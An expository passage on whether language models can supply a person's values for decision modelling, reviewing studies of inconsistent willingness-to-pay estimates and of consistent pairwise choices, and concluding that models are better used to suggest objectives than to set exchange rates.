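Values seem to be the hardest part to hand over. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied programs that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for something. Suppose a model has read the driller's interview and estimates that he would pay $9,000 for a cleaner rig and $5,000 for quieter trucks. It should estimate that he would pay $4,000 to exchange the quieter trucks for the cleaner rig. If it answers $7,000 instead, no utility function fits all three answers, and the program's recommendation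 may depend on which questions it asked. Ford and colleagues developed statistical tests for such conflicts and concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise the models' judgments.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) finds much more consistency when language models choose for themselves between pairs of outcomes. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices of seven models on four topics, including countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The two results are compatible, because a model can rank options reliably without being able to say how far apart they are, which an exchange rate requires. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers don't establish what a model will do or what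 the driller wants.

In the heart transplant experiment, language models predicted people's choices slightly less well than a weighted sum did, even though Zilberstein and colleagues had given one version of the models the fitted weights.

For now, a modeler has better reason to use a language model to suggest objectives than to set exchange rates. The driller can quickly accept or reject a suggested objective, but he may not notice a wrong exchange rate. As with any list of examples, he should write down his own objectives before reading the model's.
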